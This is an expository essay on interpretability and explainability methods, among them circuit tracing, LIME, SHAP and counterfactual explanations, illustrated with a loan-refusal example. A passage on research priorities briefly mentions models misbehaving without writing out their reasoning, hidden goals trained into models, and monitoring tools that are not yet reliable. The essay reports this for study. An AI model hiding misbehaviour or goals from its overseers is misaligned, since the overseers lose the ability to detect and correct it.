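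Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps the features and arrows that most influence the output. This typically cuts the number of features tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. A researcher then groups similar features by hand. The resulting chain of connected groups is called a *circuit*.

The circuit is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the second network, which may reach the same output in a different way. The researchers test it by *intervention*, which means suppressing or strengthening a group of features inside the original model and checking whether the output changes as the circuit predicts.

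### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have done this in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then identifying the capital of Texas. Or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

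The attribution graph contained the two-step route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to favour "Austin".

The team settled on the labels and groups before running the interventions. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave a completion that was not a capital. In the most persuasive test, they replaced the Texas features in the original sentence with the California features that were active when the sentence mentioned Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the text still said Dallas.

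Some of the other tests are less informative than they look, because the intervention technique fixes part of the network's activity in advance and so guarantees that certain internal effects match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, which aren't guaranteed to match.

The result shows that a Texas step contributes to the answer, but it only partly explains that answer. The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas features to "Austin", so the model used the shortcut as well. The method doesn't explain why attention moved information about Dallas to the end of the sentence, because it takes the attention patterns as given. The team also didn't measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams account for, including the diagram of the Dallas circuit, because they deliberately left out parts that were necessary but uninteresting.

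Ameisen and colleagues do give figures for a smaller, 18-layer model. When the second network's features replaced the MLPs entirely, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, after the team had excluded easy cases. In one graph that they present as representative, features accounted for 80% of the influence by a lenient measure and 61% by a stricter one, and the rest came from errors that nobody can interpret. An intervention had similar effects in the two networks one layer later, but the effects diverged considerably over further layers.

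Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the Dallas sentence is one of those successes.

A plausible circuit is weak evidence of how a model works until someone has tried to rule out alternatives. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent social emotions in a dead fish. They report that several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, test it against explicit alternatives and state the uncertainty. The Dallas study tested one alternative, pure memorisation, and the Sacramento result counts strongly against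 it.

### Training networks that are easier to trace

Researchers can train a network with fewer connections instead of trying to untangle an ordinary one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero, then isolates the smallest circuit that can perform each of a set of simple tasks.

One task was to close quoted text in Python with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark, one indicating that it is a quotation mark and the other indicating its type. Later in the text, an attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, and the model then predicts a matching mark. An expert can follow the whole process, including attention, which the Dallas graph leaves unexplained.

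A readable circuit for one task doesn't fully explain the weights in it, because the same weight can play a different role in other circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore examines weights one at a time. An automated procedure removes a weight, records where in a large body of text the model's behaviour changes, and scores how much of that effect a proposed explanation accounts for. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in these sparse models had such explanations, which was not true of ordinary dense models. However, sparse models are inefficient to train and keep only some of the ability of ordinary ones.

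### Whether a complete account is still the goal

By the end of 2026, two of the best-known teams in the field had stopped treating a complete account of how a model works as their main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found a complete account difficult to produce, but much of its reasoning for the change concerns urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss misbehaviour. Anthropic also needs to investigate what was happening inside its models when they acted badly.

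The team still studies what happens inside models, but often with tools that don't produce a circuit. For example, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. A good reconstruction suggests that the description contains much of the state's information, although the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. A description may show that the model represents a user's occupation without showing how this affects the answer. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already bases monitoring on such tools but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

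The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, says the team was disappointed with progress on ambitious reverse-engineering, its own and others'. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models in complex environments with long chains of reasoning. The team now chooses a concrete task, such as finding a hidden goal that researchers have trained into a model, and starts with the simplest method that might work. This is often just questioning the model or reading its written reasoning.

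Others think the ambitious goal is closer than these changes suggest. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition, including a circuit he had helped discover. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of the neuron "poles" they examined had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. If he is right, researchers can study a network's neurons directly, without a second network and the errors it introduces.

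*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some independent support for working with neurons. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. But Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. They also describe individual neurons, and nobody can yet follow how the parts combine in a whole model. Knowing what each neuron does helps with decomposability, just as it helps to know what each of the 500 features in the lender's larger formula means.

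### Who needs the mechanism

Even a perfect account of the mechanism may be useless to the refused applicant. The three-term formula is an exception because anyone who has it can work out what to change, but few applicants could do that with 500 coefficients. If the lender used a neural network, a correct circuit might show that an internal feature for unstable employment had strengthened another that favours refusal, but the applicant would still not know whether another year in the job would be enough for approval.

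The people responsible for the model have different needs. Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what training optimises, usually accuracy on past data, and what matters once people use the model. For example, he notes that the US credit-scoring company FICO cited interpretability as a reason for using a relatively simple kind of model. One of the model's inputs is a person's debt ratio. Borrowers can improve this ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which raises their score without making them better able to repay. An analyst who can see how many points the debt ratio is worth can judge how much this tactic distorts the score.

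In medicine the mismatch can be dangerous. Lipton describes a model from Caruana and colleagues that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and more of them survived. Tests on past patients would therefore have counted the model's low estimates as correct. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that had kept them alive. A doctor who can read the model's term for asthma can spot the problem before anyone uses the model. An auditor could also find it by running the model on the same patients with and without asthma, but only if they thought to test asthma.

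## What explains a single prediction?

A loan applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" wants to know what caused the refusal, and has probably never seen the lender's model. A good answer has to be accurate about the model and make sense to someone who doesn't know it. Computer scientists have mostly worked on identifying what influenced the output. Research on how people explain things to each other is a better guide to what the applicant will understand.

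### How people explain things to each other

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of its main findings is that everyday explanations are *contrastive*, meaning that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. Miller calls what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, because heat is a reason to do either.

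People often don't state the foil. The applicant might want to know why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it, why it refused them but approved a colleague, or why it refused them this year after approving them last year. These questions can have different answers, so whoever answers has to work out which one the applicant is asking.

Knowing the foil also makes the question easier to answer. Miller imagines a program that identifies spiders, beetles, bees and flies in images. The animal's six legs are enough to explain why the program labelled an image "beetle" rather than "spider". A full explanation of the label would also have to cover eyes, wings and stingers.

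Everyday explanations are also *selective*. People rarely expect a complete list of causes, and they choose one or two from many. They find statistics unsatisfying without an underlying cause, so "most people with your profile default" would be a poor answer to the applicant. Finally, explanations are *social*. The person explaining considers what the listener seems to know, and the listener can ask for more.

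Miller therefore distinguishes explanation from *causal attribution*, which is only identifying causes. Showing a lay person the full chain of causes behind an event doesn't explain the event to them, because they usually can't interpret the chain. Most of his evidence concerns people explaining events and behaviour to one another, so applying it to software is a plausible inference rather than an experimental result.

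### LIME: a simple model around one case

Most methods for explaining a single prediction use *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). "Model-agnostic" means LIME only needs to run the model, so it works on any black box.

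Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network. LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the network on each copy and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. It then fits a short linear formula to the weighted results, and the coefficients of that formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

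L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the network, π is the weight for closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features. L measures how badly g imitates f near the applicant:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The simple model receives z′, a version of each copy that people can read. For a text, z′ might record only which words are present, even if the network uses inputs that a reader can't interpret.

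Limiting an explanation's complexity forces some of the selection that Miller describes. If the lender allows only two features, the explanation has to leave out at least one of income, debt and years in the job.

The result also depends on how far LIME's altered copies are from the original case. Suppose LIME is applied to the lender's original formula, but uses only approvals and refusals and changes each figure by at most half a unit. These changes can raise the score by at most 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 4.5 points. The applicant is 8 points short, so the formula returns a refusal for every copy. LIME would give all three features a coefficient of zero, although all three affect the score.

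### SHAP: dividing the gap between features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number for each feature. They then listed three properties that such numbers should have:

- *Local accuracy*: the starting value and the contributions add up to the prediction.
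- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number does not fall.

Once someone has decided how to represent a missing feature, only one set of numbers has all three properties. These are the *Shapley values*, which come from a 1953 method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, the players are the features and the winnings are the difference between the average prediction and the one in question. The contribution of feature i is

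φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are n features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that does not include i. The term v(S) is the expected prediction given only the features in S. The second bracket is the change in that expectation from learning feature i. The first bracket weights this change by the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the expected prediction from learning feature i, taken over every order in which the features could be learned.

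For the lender's formula, the best guess without any information about the applicant is the average score of 69. Learning the applicant's income lowers the guess to 59, their years in the job to 56, and their debt to 52. If the features are independent, the order in which they are learned does not affect their contributions, and each contribution is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

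| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | 2 | −10 |
| Years in the job | 4 | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| Debt | 5 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Total | | | | −17 |

These are the same contributions as in the earlier comparison with the average applicant. In their result for linear models, Lundberg and Lee give the starting value as the formula's constant term, which is zero here. But the contributions add up to the prediction only if the starting value is the average prediction, as in their general definition.

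The order in which features are changed matters when they interact. Suppose the lender subtracts 6 more points from anyone with a debt of at least 5 and less than 5 years in the job. The applicant now scores 46. If we start from the average applicant and change the debt first, the debt lowers the score by 4 points and the shorter time in the job lowers it by 9, because it triggers the penalty. In the opposite order, the job lowers the score by 3 and the debt by 10. SHAP averages the two orders, giving −6 for years in the job and −7 for debt. Income's contribution stays at −10, so the total is −23.

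With 500 features, there are too many groups of features to evaluate, so software has to approximate the values or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

The numbers also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose one colleague has the same income and time in the job as the applicant but a debt of 3, and scores 60. Compared with this colleague, debt accounts for the whole 8-point gap. Another colleague has the same debt and time in the job as the applicant but an income of 34, and also scores 60. Compared with this colleague, income accounts for the whole gap. Both answers are correct because they use different comparisons, which gives a lender some freedom to choose the one that suits it.

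Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. Besides choosing a comparison, researchers may have to decide what counts as a missing feature and which altered inputs count as nearby. They report a test by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the features in the same order. Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure slightly different things, but a user who sees only one explanation cannot tell whether another method would have ranked the features differently.

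### What "the cause of the refusal" can mean

The sentence "Your low income caused the refusal" could be about the model's calculation, about how the model would respond to a different income, or about the world.

The statement is well supported as a description of the calculation, because income lowered this applicant's score, relative to the average applicant's, by more points than the other two features combined.

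Attribution is a less reliable guide to what the model would do with different inputs. With an average income, the applicant would score 62 and get the loan, whereas with average debt and an average time in the job they would score 59 and still fail. These results agree with the attribution. But the applicant doesn't have to aim for the average, and owing 2 thousand less would also be enough, even though debt contributed only −4. Anyone who knows the averages can work this out by recovering the weights from the lender's table. This method doesn't work for a neural network, because its response to a feature can change from one range of values to the next. To find out what a change would do, someone has to run the network on the altered inputs or ask for a counterfactual explanation.

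Attribution doesn't show that low incomes make people default, or that a higher income would make this applicant more likely to repay. It also doesn't show what happens when the applicant acts on it. If they move to a new job that pays 35, their income adds 10 points but their years in the job fall to zero, so the score drops from 52 to 50.

A feature can matter to a model even if it has no statistical relationship to the outcome. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026) gives the example of a loan model that uses age to correct other features. Age does not predict default in this example, but it affects features that do, and the model subtracts this effect. LIME could then list age as important, and a reader could easily conclude that people of a certain age are bad borrowers.

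To avoid such confusion, Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, want researchers to use "cause" only for findings from causal models, and "reason" for what they learn by observing a system's behaviour. This rule is sensible for claims about the world but seems too strict for claims about the calculation, because a program's steps cause its output, and anyone who can run the program can test this by changing an input.

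### When features are correlated

The calculation for the lender assumed that the features are independent. In real data, income tends to be correlated with debt, age and other features. When features are correlated, there are two ways to define a missing feature.

Suppose the applicant's file also records income tax, which depends only on income and which the formula ignores. The *interventional* approach fills in missing features at random from other people's files, without regard to the features already known, so income still gets −10 and tax gets 0. The *observational* approach, also called conditional, uses what the known features reveal about the missing ones. Someone who knows the tax can work out the income, so learning either one first lowers the expected score by 10, and learning the other then changes nothing. Averaged over all orders, income and tax each get −5, even though the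 formula doesn't use tax.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), using health data on 25,535 people. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Observational values also attributed part of the prediction to body mass index, which is related to the model's features but was not one of them.

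The interventional approach has a different weakness, which is that it runs the model on impossible combinations of inputs, such as an income of 30 with the tax bill of someone who earns 80. This is harmless with the lender's formula, but if a neural network uses both figures, its training data will have contained no such cases, and its output for them may mean little.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose, and they prefer interventional values for refused applicants. They tested both kinds of value on a model of loan defaults trained on data from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value, then changed up to ten features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a model of this type an interventional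 value is by definition the effect of setting that feature to its average. The test therefore confirms the arithmetic but shows little about what real applicants could change.

For scientific discovery, they prefer observational values. They simulated patients' responses to a drug, with 40 of 1,000 genes determining the response, and trained a model that tends to keep only one of several correlated genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 because it also credited genes the model had dropped. Such a ranking can help a biologist decide which genes to test, but it can't replace the tests, since a gene that is merely correlated with one that determines the response also gets credit.

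An auditor may also want to know about features that the model doesn't use directly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, which let lenders discriminate by race without asking about it. Observational Shapley values could attribute part of a decision based on postcode to race. That would be a useful warning to the auditor, but it would be false to tell an applicant that the model had used their race.

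### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin thinks that lenders, courts and hospitals shouldn't be in this position. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she writes that "explanations must be wrong". An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, and people could use the explanation instead. Any other explanation misrepresents the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of predictions, it is wrong on the other 10%, and users can't tell which.

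Rudin also objects that an explanation can match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model reached them. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. ProPublica's model might therefore summarise the predictions well without describing how COMPAS calculates them. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

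Even an accurate explanation may leave out too much. Rudin shows two *saliency maps* for a photograph of a dog. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that a network used. One map is supposed to show the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute, but they look almost the same. In Miller's terms, this explanation fits the fact and the foil equally well, as the heat does in the story about Elizabeth.

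Her argument that explanations must be wrong is sound for a simple model that is supposed to replace a black box on every input, but it doesn't apply to every statement about a single case. "With a debt of 3, this model would approve you" can be exactly true of a network with a million weights, and so can a correctly calculated set of Shapley values, though both describe the model incompletely. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation usually can't be fully faithful unless it describes the whole model, and they ask only that it match the model's behaviour near the case being explained.

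Rudin's practical advice doesn't depend on that argument. If a readable model is just as accurate, the lender gains little from a black box and an approximate explanation of it. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In her experience, readable models usually do about as well on data with meaningful features, which would include loan applications. Sokol and Flach largely agree about such data but doubt that readable models do as well on images and sound, where neural networks have the advantage. They add that organisations have older systems they can't rebuild, and that engineers need tools for finding faults.

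LIME has been useful for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to examine a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always in those about atheism. The word has nothing to do with either subject, so the program would probably have failed on other text. The explanation was only approximate, but this mattered little because a developer could check it by removing the word and running the program again, whereas an applicant with a letter from the lender can't check an explanation this way.

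### Readable models still need explaining

Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, accepts much of Rudin's criticism but rejects the idea that one must choose between readable models and explanations. He points out that people have to trust explanations of a black box because they can check them only against other explanations. Even methods with good mathematical properties can lose them in practice. For example, TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, can give a non-zero value to a feature that has no influence on the prediction.

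But reading a model doesn't answer every question about it. The lender's formula does not show which feature counted most against this applicant, or what would have changed the decision. It also does not show whether the lender treats two groups equally, because a feature that looks harmless can carry information about a sensitive one. Answering these questions requires further calculation, often with the tools people use on black boxes.

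Leblanc therefore recommends using both. People can check an explanation against a readable model, and an explanation of a simpler model has to simplify less. The lender's case supports him, since anyone with the formula can verify the attribution in a minute.

Leblanc's article is a position paper, and most of its claims have not yet been tested. It cites one study in which methods for ranking features disagreed less when models had fewer features. Leblanc also expects explanations to make people's views of a model less subjective. This seems optimistic, since someone has to choose the comparison even for a three-term formula. His proposal does not help people who have to deal with a black box that nobody can replace.

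### A call to stop explaining black boxes

Afroogh and colleagues, a group of about 50 researchers, go further than Rudin and want the field to stop using post hoc explanations to earn users' trust. They base part of their case on user studies, but they also argue that the approach is paradoxical. If a simple model explains a black box completely, the black box is interpretable and the simple model is unnecessary. If it explains the black box only in part, people need another model to explain how the two are related, then another to explain that one, and so on.

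This regress is avoidable. A partial explanation can be useful without a further explanation, but people need to know how accurate it is, and they can measure that. They can use LIME's altered copies of a case to estimate how well the simple formula imitates the model near that case. Everyday explanations are partial too, as Miller found, and people manage with them. The paradox also comes partly from the paper's definitions, under which an explanation in XAI is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

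They are more convincing when they object to developers presenting patterns inside a model as explanations of real-world disease or default. The age example shows how easily this misleads people.

Instead of explanations for users, they mainly propose that experts in the relevant field test and certify AI systems, much as regulators approve medicines. Patients take acetaminophen (paracetamol) because trials have shown that it works, although scientists don't fully understand how. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a hospital or a bank should use a model. But if experts certify that a lender's model is right in 95% of cases, a refused applicant still doesn't know whether their case is among the other 5%, or what to dispute. In the United States, Regulation B would still require the lender to give its principal reasons for the refusal.

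Afroogh and colleagues accept that LIME and SHAP help developers find faults and don't oppose using them for this, but propose calling such work "model-centered interpretability" instead of explanation.

### What the recipient already knows

Sokol and Flach define explainability by its effect on the person who receives the explanation. They describe it as a process of reasoning about transparent information, using background knowledge, that should lead to understanding. Either the person or the software can do the reasoning. Someone who can read a small decision tree and knows what its features mean may need no further explanation. If the tree is large, the same person may need a program to search it for the most similar case with a different outcome.

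On this view, whether a model is explainable depends on who is asking. Sokol and Flach cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical training wrongly assumed that the first question in a decision tree diagram concerned the most important feature. The diagram was accurate, but the readers lacked knowledge that its designers took for granted.

An explanation may also leave out or distort details and still serve its purpose. An underground map distorts distances, but passengers can still find their way with it. But a feeling of understanding is not enough, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand things and can find an explanation convincing just because someone has given one. Sokol and Flach therefore recommend testing what people can do with an explanation, including on unfamiliar problems.

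The lender's attribution could easily fail such a test. The figure in "debt: −4" is relative to the average applicant, who also has debts. Paying off the whole 5 thousand would add 20 points and bring the applicant's score to 72. But the applicant may read the −4 as the full effect of their debt and conclude that paying it all off would only raise the score to 56, still too low for a loan.

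## What does a counterfactual explanation tell the person who receives it?

A counterfactual explanation directly shows a loan applicant that owing 2 thousand less would have been enough to get the loan. The applicant cannot tell this from reading "debt: −4" in a list of attributions.

### A reason without the formula

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give counterfactual explanations to everyone affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income is £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds for contesting it, and show them what they could change to get a better result. According to *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens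 and colleagues, 2025), Martens and Provost had already used the basic idea in 2014 to explain why a program labelled a website as adult content, by listing the words whose removal would change the label.

Many changes to a file would reverse a refusal, and most of them are useless as explanations. "If you earned ten million, we would have approved you" is true of almost any lender. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change that works. They find it by solving

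min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real file, x′ is an altered file, f(x′) is the score the model gives it, and y′ is the target, which is 60 for the lender. The first term penalises altered files whose scores miss the target. The second, d, is the distance between the altered file and the real one. λ sets their relative weight. A search program finds the best altered file for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to the target.

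Suppose the distance is the number of units by which the file changes. With λ at 0.1, the best altered file has a debt of 3.31 and scores 58.75, so the lender would still refuse. With λ at 1, the debt is 3.03 and the score is 59.88. As λ grows, the debt approaches 3 and the score approaches 60.

The search depends only on how the score responds to altered files, so nobody has to understand how f works to run it. The neural network in one of their tests had 941 weights, and a list of them would have meant nothing to the people it scored. Anyone allowed to run the model can check the finished statement by entering the altered file. However, the lender's software may need more than the ability to run the model. The search in the 2017 paper uses gradients, which measure how quickly the score changes as each input changes, and Shmueli and colleagues note that some later methods need the training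 data.

### Nearest by which measure?

The refused applicant has an income of 30, 4 years in the job and a debt of 5, and is 8 points short of the 60 needed. There are three ways to bring the score to exactly 60 by changing only one feature.

| Change | Distance in raw units | Typical spread | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 30 to 34 | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Years in the job from 4 to 6⅔ | 2.67 | 3 | 0.89 |
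| Debt from 5 to 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Which counterfactual is nearest depends on the units, which are arbitrary. With debt recorded in thousands, the counterfactual that changes debt is nearest. If the lender recorded debt in hundreds, the same change would count as 20 instead of 2, and the counterfactual that changes years in the job would be nearest.

To avoid this, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's typical spread, which they measure as the median distance of past cases from the feature's median. A change of 4 is small for a feature that commonly varies by 10. With the spreads in the table, the nearest change is now to income. The model, the applicant and the refusal are the same, but the letter's recommendation changes from owing less to earning more.

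The result also depends on how the program combines changes. Squaring the changes before adding them favors several small changes over one large one. In raw units, the nearest file the lender would approve would then have an income of 30.55, 4.83 years in the job and a debt of 3.90. Few applicants would know what to do with that information. Adding the changes without squaring them tends to leave most features unchanged, which is why the 2017 paper favors this method.

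The paper shows these effects on the network with 941 weights, which predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. Each counterfactual describes changes that would have given a student an average prediction. For one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the unscaled, squared distance produced a counterfactual with a grade average of 5.3, which is off the usual American scale. Scaling the changes and not squaring them kept the grade average at 3.3 and raised the exam score to 33.5. Both versions also changed the student's race to white.

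That last change is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The published explanations for three white students came from the same network but did not change race. So an applicant whose explanation doesn't mention race can't conclude that race made no difference.

Scaling each feature by its spread in the data still doesn't measure how hard a change is for the person who has to make it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two hypothetical competing lenders. In one lender's data, a year in the job is equivalent to $5,000 of income, and in the other's it is equivalent to $10,000. The lenders could give the same person different advice only because their data differ. It would be better to compare changes by the money, effort or time they require, but a lender rarely knows how much a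 change would require, and the amount differs from one applicant to the next.

### Several changes instead of one

If the lender can't know which change suits the applicant, it can offer a choice. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method called DiCE that searches for several altered files at once. For k files c₁ to cₖ, it minimises

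(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × det(K)

The first term penalises files that don't get the desired outcome, and the second penalises distance from the real file. The third rewards variety using det(K), the determinant of a grid of numbers K whose entry for each pair of files is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). For two files, the determinant is close to 0 when they are nearly identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. With the lender's scaled distances, the pair "income 34" and "income 34.5" has a determinant of 0.09, while "income 34" and "debt 3" has one of 0.91. DiCE would therefore favour the second pair unless its extra distance from the real file outweighed the gain in variety.

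On four datasets, almost all the counterfactuals DiCE returned got the desired outcome. They were generally more varied than those from competing methods, but further from the original cases. Mothilal and colleagues regard this trade-off as unavoidable and let users choose the balance between variety and closeness.

A varied set of suggestions can still include unusable ones. In one DiCE example, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For a single 22-year-old woman who had finished high school, one of the four altered files described a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. DiCE lets users rule out such suggestions by fixing features like age and sex, or by setting a range for others. It remains a common starting point, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) builds on it.

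Barocas and colleagues warn that a long enough list of explanations would reveal the model. Three are enough for the lender's formula. If 4 thousand more income, 2⅔ more years and 2 thousand less debt are each just sufficient, they must all be worth the same number of points. An applicant who guesses that the score is a weighted sum can then work out the relative weights and predict the decision for anyone. Reconstructing a neural network would take far more explanations, but a company that wants to keep its model secret still has a reason to offer few.

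### Changing the file and changing the world

Suppose the letter recommends an income of 34, and the applicant finds a new job that pays exactly that. Their years in the job fall to 0, so the score drops to 48 and the lender refuses again.

The explanation was accurate. A file with an income of 34, 4 years in the job and a debt of 5 would have scored 60, but taking a new job also reset the applicant's years in the job to zero. Barocas and colleagues use income and years in the job to illustrate what they call a hidden assumption, that changing a feature corresponds to an action a person can take. In a new job, the applicant would need an income of 40. If they stayed and waited a year for a raise, 32.5 would be enough, because the extra year is worth 3 points. The letter includes neither figure, and an applicant told only about income may not know that the lender counts years in the job at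 all.

Researchers use the word *recourse* for steps a person can take in the world to get a different decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that a method for recommending recourse should search for actions instead of altered files. They look for the action A that minimises

cost(A), subject to h(x(A)) ≠ h(x)

where h is the decision and x(A) is the file the person would have after taking the action. To predict that file, the method needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others.

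In their example, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. Counterfactual explanations would suggest a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people in this world save 30% of their salary. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Work out what is particular to this applicant. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the other $2,500 of the balance came from elsewhere.
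2. Set the salary to the value under consideration, such as $85,000.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The total is now $85,000 + $140,000 = $225,000, and the lender approves. A raise of $10,000 is enough, although the explanation specified $25,000. The specified change was larger than this applicant needed, but too small for the applicant who changed jobs. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing only the features named in an explanation is sure to work only if those features don't influence any others.

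The researchers also compared the two approaches on German credit data. For 50 people whom the model classed as risky, the actions implied by nearest counterfactual explanations took on average 39% more effort than the causal method's with one kind of model, and 65% more with another. These results are only as reliable as the causal equations, which the researchers fitted to the data after deciding which features influence which. A lender would have to make similar guesses about its own customers. The basic method also assumes that each action directly changes only one feature. The paper leaves exceptions, such as finding a better-paid job, to later work.

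Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their method treats features as independent, but argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to lay people, and that one use of an explanation is to help people find mistakes in their data. If the lender typed an income of 30 when the applicant earns 34, the explanation shows that the mistake decided the case, without the need for a causal model. This is a good defence of counterfactual explanations as grounds for a complaint, but it does little to help an applicant who wants advice.

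### Two uses of one word

The term "counterfactual" may itself encourage people to treat these explanations as advice, because scientists also use it when they study causes and effects. Shmueli and colleagues compare the two uses, defining a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue. In causal inference, the branch of statistics used to estimate things like whether a drug works, researchers choose the "if" part and estimate what would follow. A counterfactual explanation starts with a fixed outcome, such as an approval, and the method looks for an "if" part that leads to it.

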